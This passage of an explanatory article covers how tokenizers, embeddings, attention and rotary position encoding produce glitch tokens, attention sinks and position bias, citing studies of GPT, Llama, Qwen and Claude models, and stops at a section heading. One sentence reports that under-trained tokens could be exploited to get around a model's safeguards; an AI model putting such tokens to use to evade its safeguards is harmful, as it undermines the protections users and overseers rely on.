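# Glitch tokens, attention sinks and position bias in transformer language models

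## How a language model reads tokens and positions

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A token is a word, a word fragment or a short run of bytes, with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Glitch tokens, attention sinks and position bias are effects that depend much more on which tokens are in the text and where they appear than on what the text means.

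Land and Bartolo found in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" a probability below 1% even in repetitive prompts that make any ordinary token a likely continuation. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, attention in every layer above the bottom two goes heavily to the first token of the text, regardless of its relevance. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A model can also miss a fact in the middle of a long input that it finds when the same fact is at the start or end. Lee describes this pattern as U-shaped performance in retrieval tasks in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

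This section covers the decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right and writes one token at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture for the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Explanations that depend on a model's internals are therefore based mostly on models with published weights.

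### From text to token numbers

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text before the neural network processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words because translation systems then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no entry for any other word. The algorithm starts with single characters and an end-of-word marker, written "·" here. It counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats.

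Their toy sample has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges are:

1. r + · → r·
2. l + o → lo
3. lo + w → low
4. e + r· → er·

At first, five pairs tie at two occurrences each, so the order of the early merges is arbitrary. By the fourth merge, "e" followed by "r·" is the only pair that still occurs twice.

The word "lower" is not in the sample. The tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in order, which leaves two tokens, "low" and "er·". The vocabulary now has 15 entries, made up of the sample's ten different letters, one marker and four merged tokens. If the tokenizer numbers them in order of creation, the model receives "lower" as 14, 15.

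A merge adds an entry and deletes none. "lo" keeps its number, 13, although every "lo" in the sample now sits inside "low".

Real vocabularies are much larger. Land and Bartolo list sizes from 32,000 entries for Llama 2 to 256,000 for Google's Gemma. Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, and they commonly attach the space to the front of a word, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts with a space. Developers usually derive the merge rules from a smaller text sample than the one they train the model on, and the two may not match.

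### Embeddings and the residual stream

The network uses a token's number only to select a row from the input embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for each vocabulary entry. The token "low" is number 14, so the model receives row 14 and nothing else about it. The model does not receive the spelling, and the closeness of 14 to 15 does not imply that the two tokens are related.

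The selected row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every layer then updates it in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as additions:

x′ = x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so "er·" can draw on "low" only through attention, the one part that moves information between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) accordingly treats the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

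Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

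Modern models also rescale the vector before each block reads it. For example, Llama 2 divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. An entry hundreds of times larger than the rest would make this divisor much larger and so shrink the other entries the block reads.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector x at the last position with the output embeddings, one vector u for each vocabulary entry. The dot product of x with a token's output embedding is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

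p(t) = exp(x · uₜ) / Σₛ exp(x · uₛ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which has 15 entries in the toy case. Because x is also a sum, each score is the sum of contributions from the layers and one from the last token's input embedding. Elhage and colleagues call the embedding's contribution the direct path and find that it often carries simple word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A poor input embedding therefore affects the prediction both directly and through every layer that reads it.

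A model can keep separate matrices for its input and output embeddings, or use one matrix for both, which is called tying the embeddings. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used tied embeddings. Its English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and 512-dimensional embeddings, so each additional matrix would have added about 19 million parameters. Land and Bartolo list GPT-2, Gemma and Cohere's Command R as tied, and Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 as untied.

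Whether a model ties its input and output embedding matrices affects how training changes a rare token's rows. In an untied model, a token's input row gets a learning signal only when the token occurs in the training text. Its output row changes at every step because the softmax scores every entry in the vocabulary. In a tied model, a single row receives both kinds of update.

### What one attention head computes

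An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at position i is matched against the keys at the positions it may read, and the head then averages the values according to the match:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √dₖ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and dₖ is the number of dimensions in a key. Both sums run over the positions from 1 to i. Another learned matrix maps the output oᵢ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

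Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot product by √dₖ because longer keys would otherwise produce larger scores and push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. The paper's base model used eight heads with 64 dimensions each.

Two properties of these formulas matter for everything that follows.

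A head's attention weights at any position must sum to one. If the scaled scores at position 2 of "low er·" are 2 for "low" and 0 for "er·", the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of −8 and −10 give exactly the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If both scores are −8, a very poor match for each token, the weights are still 0.5 and 0.5. A head with finite scores therefore can't attend to nothing, and it can add close to nothing only by putting its weight where the value vector is short.

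The other property comes from the causal mask. During training the model predicts every token of a text in parallel, so the mask has to hide later tokens from each position. Vaswani and colleagues do this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. Each position can then attend only to itself and earlier positions. Position 1 has no earlier positions, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever the score.

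The causal mask stops information from any other token from reaching position 1, so the vector there depends only on the first token at every layer. Lee describes the first token as never being updated through attention, which is slightly too strong, since each head still adds a transformed copy of the token's own value. In a text of n tokens, all n positions can attend to the first token, but only the final position can attend to the last.

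### How position enters

Attention by itself barely depends on token order. In the first layer, swapping two earlier tokens does not change the weighted sum at a later position, because the scores depend only on the token vectors. The causal mask gives deeper layers some information about order, but designers usually encode position explicitly.

The oldest solution adds a position vector to each embedding. "low" then enters the model as row 14 plus the vector for its position, so the sum at position 1 differs from the sum at position 500. Vaswani and colleagues tried learned vectors, one for each position, and fixed vectors built from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results. They kept the fixed version because it might extend to texts longer than any in training, whereas a learned table has no vectors for positions past its last row.

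Later methods encode the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Google's T5, for example, adds a learned number to each attention score based on how far apart the two tokens are. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) divides position encodings into three generations: absolute encodings, relative encodings and rotary position embedding (RoPE). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls RoPE the predominant method, and *ExPe* (2025) lists Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that use RoPE.

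RoPE rotates the queries and keys and leaves the embeddings unchanged. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the two-dimensional case, in which the angle of rotation is a multiple of the position. With a step of 10 degrees, a query at position 9 turns by 90 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, so the angle between them changes by 50. At positions 109 and 104, they turn by 1,090 and 1,040 degrees, and the difference is again 50. The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and rotation doesn't change their lengths. The score therefore depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions.

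A real head has many more than two dimensions. RoPE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, so some pairs are sensitive to small shifts in position and others change slowly over long distances. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) describes this as a set of rotations in two-dimensional subspaces. Standard RoPE does not rotate the values, so position affects how much weight a head gives a token's value but not the value itself.

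RoPE therefore also gives the first position no label of its own. In a model that uses it, the mask and whichever token comes first set position 1 apart.

### The start marker and the cache

The first token is often the same for every input, because many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special vocabulary entry that stands for no word, before the text. Position 1 attends only to itself, so a BOS token there has the same vector at a given layer whatever text follows. However, Xiao and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers added the BOS token before they cut the text into training chunks, so the first token in each chunk was mostly random.

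To generate text, the model produces a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each new query uses the keys and values of all earlier positions. Later tokens cannot alter these keys and values, so the software can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds one key and one value for every token, in every head of every layer. It does not keep past queries, because they are not used again. For a decoder with the dimensions of the 2017 base model (6 layers, 8 heads and 64 dimensions per head), the cache holds 6,144 numbers per token.

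The cache grows with every token, so engineers have a reason to discard parts of it. The context window is a separate limit on the number of tokens a model is built to take in at once, which was about 4,000 for Llama 2.

### Why the three effects belong together

Glitch tokens, attention sinks and position bias each follow from how a transformer represents tokens, order or attention. If training barely updated a token's embedding row, the model cannot use the token's spelling instead. Attention weights must sum to one, so each query has to assign them even when nothing in the text matches it, and the causal mask makes the first position available to every query. The mask and the position encoding together also give tokens at different positions unequal paths to the final prediction.

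Lee explicitly connects sinks and position bias. He treats the causal mask as a directed graph in which information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, and derives both effects from the shape of that graph. The argument is theoretical and relies on other groups' experiments, so it identifies a plausible common cause but does not measure how much of either effect the mask explains. It does not cover glitch tokens, which are less closely related to the other two because a glitch token usually has a fault in its embedding, while sinks and position bias concern how much each position contributes to the others.

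Glitch tokens, attention sinks and position bias can all occur with ordinary prompts. Several of the under-trained tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are usernames or pieces of them, which anyone might paste into a question. Xiao and colleagues saw attention sinks in averages over 256 short sentences, and a model can miss information in the middle of a long document. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could also exploit under-trained tokens to get around a model's safeguards.

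## How unused tokens get into a vocabulary, and what they do

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They sorted the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters, most of which held related words. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings had no apparent connection to the words in the cluster and rarely belonged to it.

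In the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, many of the odd tokens are among those closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports that in the largest GPT-2 they tend to lie as far from the average as possible. Closeness to the average therefore can't be what makes a token odd.

Web searches explained little, so they tried the strings on ChatGPT. Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

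### The search through the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins then put each of the 50,257 tokens into prompts such as "Please repeat the string '…' back to me" and ran them on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0, so the model picked the most probable token each time and should have given the same reply to the same prompt. An automatic comparison ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They asked ChatGPT to copy out the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which narrowed the set to 374.

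Rumbelow and Watkins called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". They admit that the definition is fuzzy, but examples make the difference clear. When asked to repeat "bsite" and "ignty", ChatGPT wrote "website" and "sovereignty". Both replies contain the requested string, so the model evidently read the token correctly and then completed a word that almost never appears in pieces.

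Replies to the "truly weird" tokens usually had no such connection to the input. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception", but more often its reply broke off after the opening quotation mark. The GPT-3 model gave more varied replies. It replied that it couldn't hear the question, spelled out unrelated words letter by letter, or answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

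Some replies also changed from run to run at temperature 0. For " guiActiveUn", the GPT-3 model produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that an unfamiliar token leaves several continuations with almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determine which one the model picks.

A copying experiment in the follow-up is better evidence than the insults and jokes that drew most of the attention. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J are not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins showed them three examples of a string copied exactly and then gave them a fourth string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the anomalous tokens and the largest copied 43, though they copied at least 82 of the words and at least 89 of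 the nonsense strings.

The nonsense strings are the important control. A model can easily copy a string that nobody has written before if the tokenizer breaks it into familiar pieces, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single unfamiliar token.

### How a token loses its training text

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation, and later work has largely borne it out. The failure develops in four steps:

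1. A developer runs BPE on a sample of text. A string that recurs often enough in the sample, such as the username on thousands of forum posts, ends up as one token.
2. The developer fixes the vocabulary and then trains the model on a different or more carefully filtered body of text. If the pages with the username are missing from it, the token occurs rarely or never, but its entry stays.
3. The token's input embedding therefore stays largely untrained.
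4. A user types the string. The tokenizer applies its merges as usual and produces the single token, which hides the familiar pieces that the model could have copied.

Reddit usernames are the best-known source of unused tokens. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison traces that token to a probable owner, the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is also a Reddit username. Other tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity", look like field names from online shop software. Such text is common on the raw web, and a developer who wants readable prose has good reason to filter it out.

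A token can also become rare in the training text without any filtering. BPE never deletes an entry, so a vocabulary accumulates fragments that the tokenizer seldom outputs. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " practition" (number 17,629) and " practitioner" (32,110). *A new class of glitch tokens*, a post that traces such fragments, reports only 13 uses of " practition" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Most of them come from misspellings or stray line breaks.

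Fragments are often identifiable from their token numbers. BPE creates the shorter piece first, and if that piece almost never occurs outside a longer string, the next merge creates the longer string. For example, "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are tokens 40,240, 40,241 and 40,242.

A typing error can make the tokenizer output a fragment that it would normally merge into a longer token. According to the post, the tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", not into " practitioner" and "r", because "err" has the number 8,056 and so its merge comes long before the one that completes " practitioner".

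The same post calls it unlikely that developers had excluded most glitch tokens from the training data, but leaves the argument to a sequel. Fragments can't explain every case, because the longest string in a family isn't part of any longer token. Two such strings, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and " TheNitromeFan", are on the 2023 list. For these, a difference between the two bodies of text is still the more natural explanation.

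### Bytes, reserved entries and single documents

Land and Bartolo examined the vocabularies of open models and found several other ways that unused tokens get in. One comes from UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, which writes each character as one to four bytes and never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values (192, 193 and 245 to 255). A tokenizer that starts from all 256 bytes therefore has 13 entries that no valid text can use. Some tokenizers avoid this by including only the other 243. The vocabularies of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral also contain byte tokens for ordinary letters that already have a token of their own, so the tokenizer never outputs the byte version.

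Developers also add entries by hand, such as padding markers and numbered placeholders for possible use in fine-tuning. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. These are mostly deliberate and harmless as long as the software keeps them out of user input. A few supposedly unused markers show signs of training, probably because programming guides and code repositories mention them as plain text.

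Mistakes in text processing can also add tokens to a vocabulary. The vocabulary of 01.AI's Yi 9B contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that a faulty script turned the code for a new line into the letter "n" in the sample text used to build the tokenizer. In GPT-2, every control character except the newline appears untrained, even the tab, which suggests that the training text was cleaned in a way that user input is not.

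The two researchers could trace some tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to individual documents, because its developers published the text from which they built the tokenizer. One document alone produced several very long tokens by repeating a long run of dummy Latin to demonstrate the maximum length of Java variable names. A single file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch" and other tokens for Swiss German dialects.

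BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. A string repeated throughout one file can therefore outweigh a word that appears once in each of a thousand files. The model then has too little varied text from which to learn the string's token, even though the developer may have filtered nothing out.

### Same vocabulary, different training text

Many developers reuse another model's tokenizer to save work. Two models can therefore have the same vocabulary but different training text, which is close to a natural experiment. Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked most suspicious, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all of their repetitive prompts.

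| Vocabulary | Model | Training text compared with the tokenizer's text | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | same developer, partly different | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | same developer, partly different | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | another developer's data | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | another developer's data | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same dataset (the Pile) | 10 / 993 |
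| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same dataset (the Pile) | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | another developer's data | 178 / 993 |

The models in each group share essentially the same vocabulary, so the vocabulary can't explain the differences between them. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model whose vocabulary first included it. The differences are clearer in the GPT-NeoX group, whose vocabulary is about as large as GPT-2's. The two models whose training text matches that vocabulary have hardly any confirmed tokens, but OLMo has almost 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX 20B.

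The count also depends on the model. Google's Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, although they share a vocabulary. OLMo and GPT-NeoX treat unused embeddings differently during training, which may have widened the gap between them. Still, a factor of 18 is much larger than the factor of four between the two Gemmas, and reuse raises the count in both groups of the table. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, a mismatch between the two bodies of text matters most.

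Alibaba's Qwen1.5 extends OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens failed. Some of these came from OpenAI's vocabulary, including " ForCanBeConverted", which also fails in Llama 3 and StableLM2. Alibaba added others, such as archaic Chinese characters.

Matching the tokenizer's training text to the model's does not eliminate unused tokens, because BPE still leaves fragments in the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that were built on the same corpus and share the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE and the other switched to tokens that span several words. In small Llama-style models trained with each, the multi-word version had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of dummy entries that never occurred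 in training. This suggests that BPE fills part of a large vocabulary with strings too rare to learn, though the comparison used only embeddings and did not test how the models behave when given the tokens.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

A glitch token belongs to a particular vocabulary, so a new tokenizer can remove old glitch tokens and introduce others. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a search for anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes this change at OpenAI. The newer tokenizer breaks an old problem string into five common tokens, which GPT-4 handles without difficulty. This is good evidence that the fault lies in the token, since the string differs only in how it is divided. However, " davidjl" still had its own token, and Willison reports that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

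The newer vocabulary also had faulty entries. Land and Bartolo gave commercial models a list of supposed passwords that included suspect tokens, and asked them to reformat the list without changing the passwords. Every pre-GPT-4o OpenAI model they tested failed on many of these tokens. Some models then could not tell their wrong copy from the original, and others started repeating text. GPT-4o's new tokenizer had its own problem tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. In Anthropic's Claude 2.1, some leftover fragments caused errors that did not recur in the Claude 3 models.

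Similar cases have turned up since. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, relays a test in which the two DeepSeek models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The reply was in the wrong language and script but close in meaning, so the token probably had some training, though not enough for the model to reproduce its spelling.

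The best first-hand evidence from 2026 comes from open models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole vocabularies of ten models and found that Qwen3.8-27B fails on "rastructure" but handles "Infrastructure" correctly. This looks like the old fragment problem, since the tokenizer needs the shorter token to build the longer one. However, the paper's definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's and includes any token that a model cannot repeat, spell or count the characters of. A model that miscounts letters may still have read the token correctly.

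Tang and colleagues also name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as current models with glitch tokens, but the evidence is thin. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop. An under-trained token can cause such a loop, but so can a prompt made up of ordinary tokens, as tests of Opus 5 show.

### Unfinished prompts in Claude Opus 5

In a July 2026 forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 gave very strange replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. The replies read like other people's prompts, and Hruss at first suspected a leak of user data. He came to think that Claude was continuing the message as unfinished text, as models do before they are trained as assistants. When he asked where the text in the replies had come from, Claude consistently said it came from his own prompt.

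Other users reported mixed results in the comments. One got the effect about 70% of the time after correcting the dash. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API.

The details fit an unfinished prompt much better than a glitch token, which a model fails to read correctly. Here the model answered "see the math proof below" with a proof and "see the story below" with a story, so it had read those words correctly and acted on them.

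*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) measured a closely related trigger. A message containing only "---", which marks a dividing line in Markdown, often led Opus 5 to write an essay or short story. "##", the mark for a heading, had the same effect, but neither two dashes nor the HTML tag for a dividing line did. When the message was a file header cut off at "layout: post", the replies continued the last word with "_id:" or "_title:". One reply to an almost empty message repeated "Done." 27 times among other short lines before it recovered.

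These characters are common in web documents, so lack of training is an unlikely cause. In the blog's tests, "---" produced a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls when there was no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). After the author added a line saying that Claude was chatting with a user, it produced none in 24 calls, and Claude asked what the user wanted. An under-trained embedding would be equally poor with or without that line.

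Claude Opus 5 itself ran these tests and drafted the analysis, and some comparisons used very few calls. But the difference between 0 in 24 and at least 7 in 12 is too large to be due to chance, and it agrees with what Hruss had concluded from a different prompt.

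## What missing training does to a token's vectors

In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, when a token never occurs in the training text, training still updates its output embedding at every step, but its input embedding gets no learning signal. The two vectors therefore end up in very different states.

### The output embedding drifts

Let x be the model's final vector at one position in the training text, uᵢ the output embedding of vocabulary entry i, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to that entry. The loss is −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient for each output embedding:

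∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢₜ) x

Here δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the correct token's embedding moves towards x and every other embedding moves away from x in proportion to its token's probability.

An unused token is never the correct one. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, its embedding after any number of steps is

u = u₀ − η Σ p x

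where u₀ is the random starting vector and the sum runs over all training positions. Take two positions with final vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), and suppose the token's probability is 0.01 at both. The pushes are proportional to (−0.01, −0.02) and (−0.01, 0.02), which add up to (−0.02, 0). The second entries cancel because they differ from one text to the next, while the first entries build up because the final vectors share them. Over billions of positions, the embedding moves away from the average final vector. Every unused token gets nearly the same sum, whatever its spelling, so they all drift in the same direction.

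Because of this drift, the model almost never produces the token. An embedding of (−3, 0) scores −3 against both vectors in the example. If the final vectors had nothing in common, no embedding could score low against all of them, because lowering the score in one text would raise it in another.

Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the shared direction acts as a learned constant that gives very low scores to tokens that never come next. Their results for OLMo v1.7, for which they had token counts from the training data, are consistent with this. The closer a token's output embedding is to those of known unused entries, the less often the token occurs in training.

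*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested the push by switching off parts of the gradient during training. The gradient pushes a rare token's embedding away from texts where the correct next token is a common one, and from texts where it is another rare one. The paper found that the push away from the first kind of text is the main reason embeddings crowd into a narrow region.

Most developers train with the Adam optimizer, which makes the drift stronger than plain gradient descent does. Plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding where it started, because the probabilities sum to one and the correct token's move therefore exactly balances all the others. For this reason, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk call the explanation in *Too Much in Common* (Biś et al., 2021) incomplete. That paper attributes the crowding to every embedding except the correct one moving in the same direction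 at each step.

Adam upsets this balance by dividing each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If one token's gradients are always a hundred times smaller than another's, its divisor is also a hundred times smaller, so the first token can move just as far. In GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters, the mean of all the embeddings ended up 82% as long as a typical embedding. A version of Adam with one divisor for the whole vocabulary cut this to 3%. An unused token drifts under any of these methods because nothing pulls it back, but standard Adam moves it much further.

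### The input embedding fades or stays put

If a model's input embeddings are separate from its output embeddings, the gradient for an unused token's input vector is exactly zero. Only weight decay, which routinely shrinks weights towards zero, can still change the vector. In its common form, weight decay multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate.

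With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997. The vector loses half its length about every 23,100 steps, and after 100,000 steps only about 5% is left. In practice, developers lower the learning rate during training. If it falls in a straight line to zero over those 100,000 steps, the sum of the learning rates is halved and about 22% of the length is left. Decay doesn't change the vector's direction, so it keeps the random direction it started with.

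Not every developer applies decay in this way, as Land and Bartolo found when they compared models.

| Design | Unused token's input vector | Unused token's output vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices, decay on all weights | shrinks towards zero | drifts in the shared direction | OLMo v1.7 |
| Separate matrices, decay only on weights in use | keeps its starting value | drifts in the shared direction | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
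| Separate matrices, no decay on embeddings | keeps its starting value | drifts in the shared direction | OLMo v1 |
| Tied embeddings | same vector as the output | drifts in the shared direction | GPT-2, Gemma |

In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, a short input vector is still a good sign of an unused token because the starting values are low, but in OLMo v1, vector length can no longer be used to identify unused tokens.

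With tied embeddings, an unused token has only one vector, and its gradient updates come only from the output side. The first layer therefore receives a vector that training has shaped only to keep the token from being predicted.

Ordinary tokens in tied models have a milder form of this problem. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained a tied version of OLMo-1B and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient in the first 1,000 steps. They also compared a released tied OLMo-1B with its untied counterpart. After a linear mapping, the tied embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output embeddings and 0.53 with the untied input embeddings. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.)

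Lopardo and colleagues tested the cause by multiplying the input-side gradients by five. The similarity to the output embeddings fell slightly, from 0.384 to 0.369, but they ran each setting only once. The drop supports their explanation, though its small size suggests that the imbalance is hard to correct this way.

### Why the same strings appeared at cluster centres

Short input vectors can also explain why Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same few strings nearest to the centres of unrelated clusters.

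If every member of a cluster has length 1, the centre is shorter, say 0.5, because it is the average of vectors that point in different directions. The average squared distance from the members to the centre is then 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so a typical distance is about 0.87. A vector of almost zero length is only about 0.5 from the centre, closer than a typical member. A token with such a vector can be the nearest token to many centres, even though it belongs to at most one cluster.

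This works for GPT-J, which has separate matrices, but not for GPT-2, whose tied embeddings drift. In the smallest GPT-2, the average may have drifted with the unused tokens and so stayed close to them. That doesn't explain why the odd tokens in the largest GPT-2, which has the same design, lie so far from the average. In either case, the tokens can lie close to one another, and *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) uses this clustering to search for them.

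### Failing to read and failing to say

To repeat a token, a model has to read it and then produce it. Missing training damages both abilities, but they are separate failures.

The reading failure comes from the input vector. In models such as Llama 2, the rescaling before each block brings even a vector that has shrunk to almost nothing back towards normal size. The first layer therefore receives a random direction at nearly full strength, unless the vector is so short that a small constant in the divisor limits the rescaling. The residual stream still holds the short version, and whatever the first layers add soon outweighs it, which leaves later layers little information to identify the token.

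A model's failure to produce a token comes from the token's output vector, and it can occur even when the model has learned to process that token as input. For example, Land and Bartolo found clear signs of training in the embeddings of Jamba's start-of-text marker, yet Jamba never gave the marker a probability above about 10⁻⁸ in their repetitive prompts. At that probability, the marker's logit is roughly 18 below that of a near-certain competitor. Jamba probably never learned to produce the marker because it appears only in inputs, so the model never had to predict it.

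An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that reading a glitch token is usually a bigger problem for a model than writing it. They replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. When they searched for the best replacement for each token, about 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models passed tests that they had previously failed. The text was identical, so the fault must lie in how the model receives it. The swap doesn't raise the original token's low output score, but a model that has read the replacement tokens can also write them.

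This is weaker evidence about under-trained tokens in particular. The paper's broad definition covers 17% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and includes letter-counting errors, which shorter pieces could reduce even if the original token had plenty of training.

### What happens in the middle layers

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0 and counted the 6,425 failures as glitch tokens. They recorded the attention weights and the internal values of the feed-forward blocks as the model processed these tokens and an equal number of ordinary ones.

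The feed-forward values for ordinary tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. In the examples from Qwen-7B-Chat, ordinary tokens mostly produced attention weights between 0 and 0.2, but glitch tokens produced many between 0.8 and 1. In Mistral-7B the typical weights were closer together, at about 0.5 for ordinary tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

In Llama 2, the differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, the last part of the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small early disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. They sorted the tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly, and layers near the output largely hold the answer the model is about to give. Those layers would therefore differ between right and wrong answers wherever the fault began.

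The sample is also broad. Most of its 6,425 tokens probably had a fair amount of training, since Land and Bartolo, using a stricter test, confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues changed the feed-forward values in layers 19 to 28, raising those that are high for nearly all ordinary tokens and lowering those that are always low for them. This correction repaired about half of the glitch tokens on average across five models. The abnormal values therefore help cause the failure, but a correction in a late layer can make up for a fault that began much earlier. Tang and colleagues intervened before the first layer and report that this repaired more tokens than methods that alter the model's internals, which suggests that the fault usually starts in the input vector.

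### A test on OpenAI's open model

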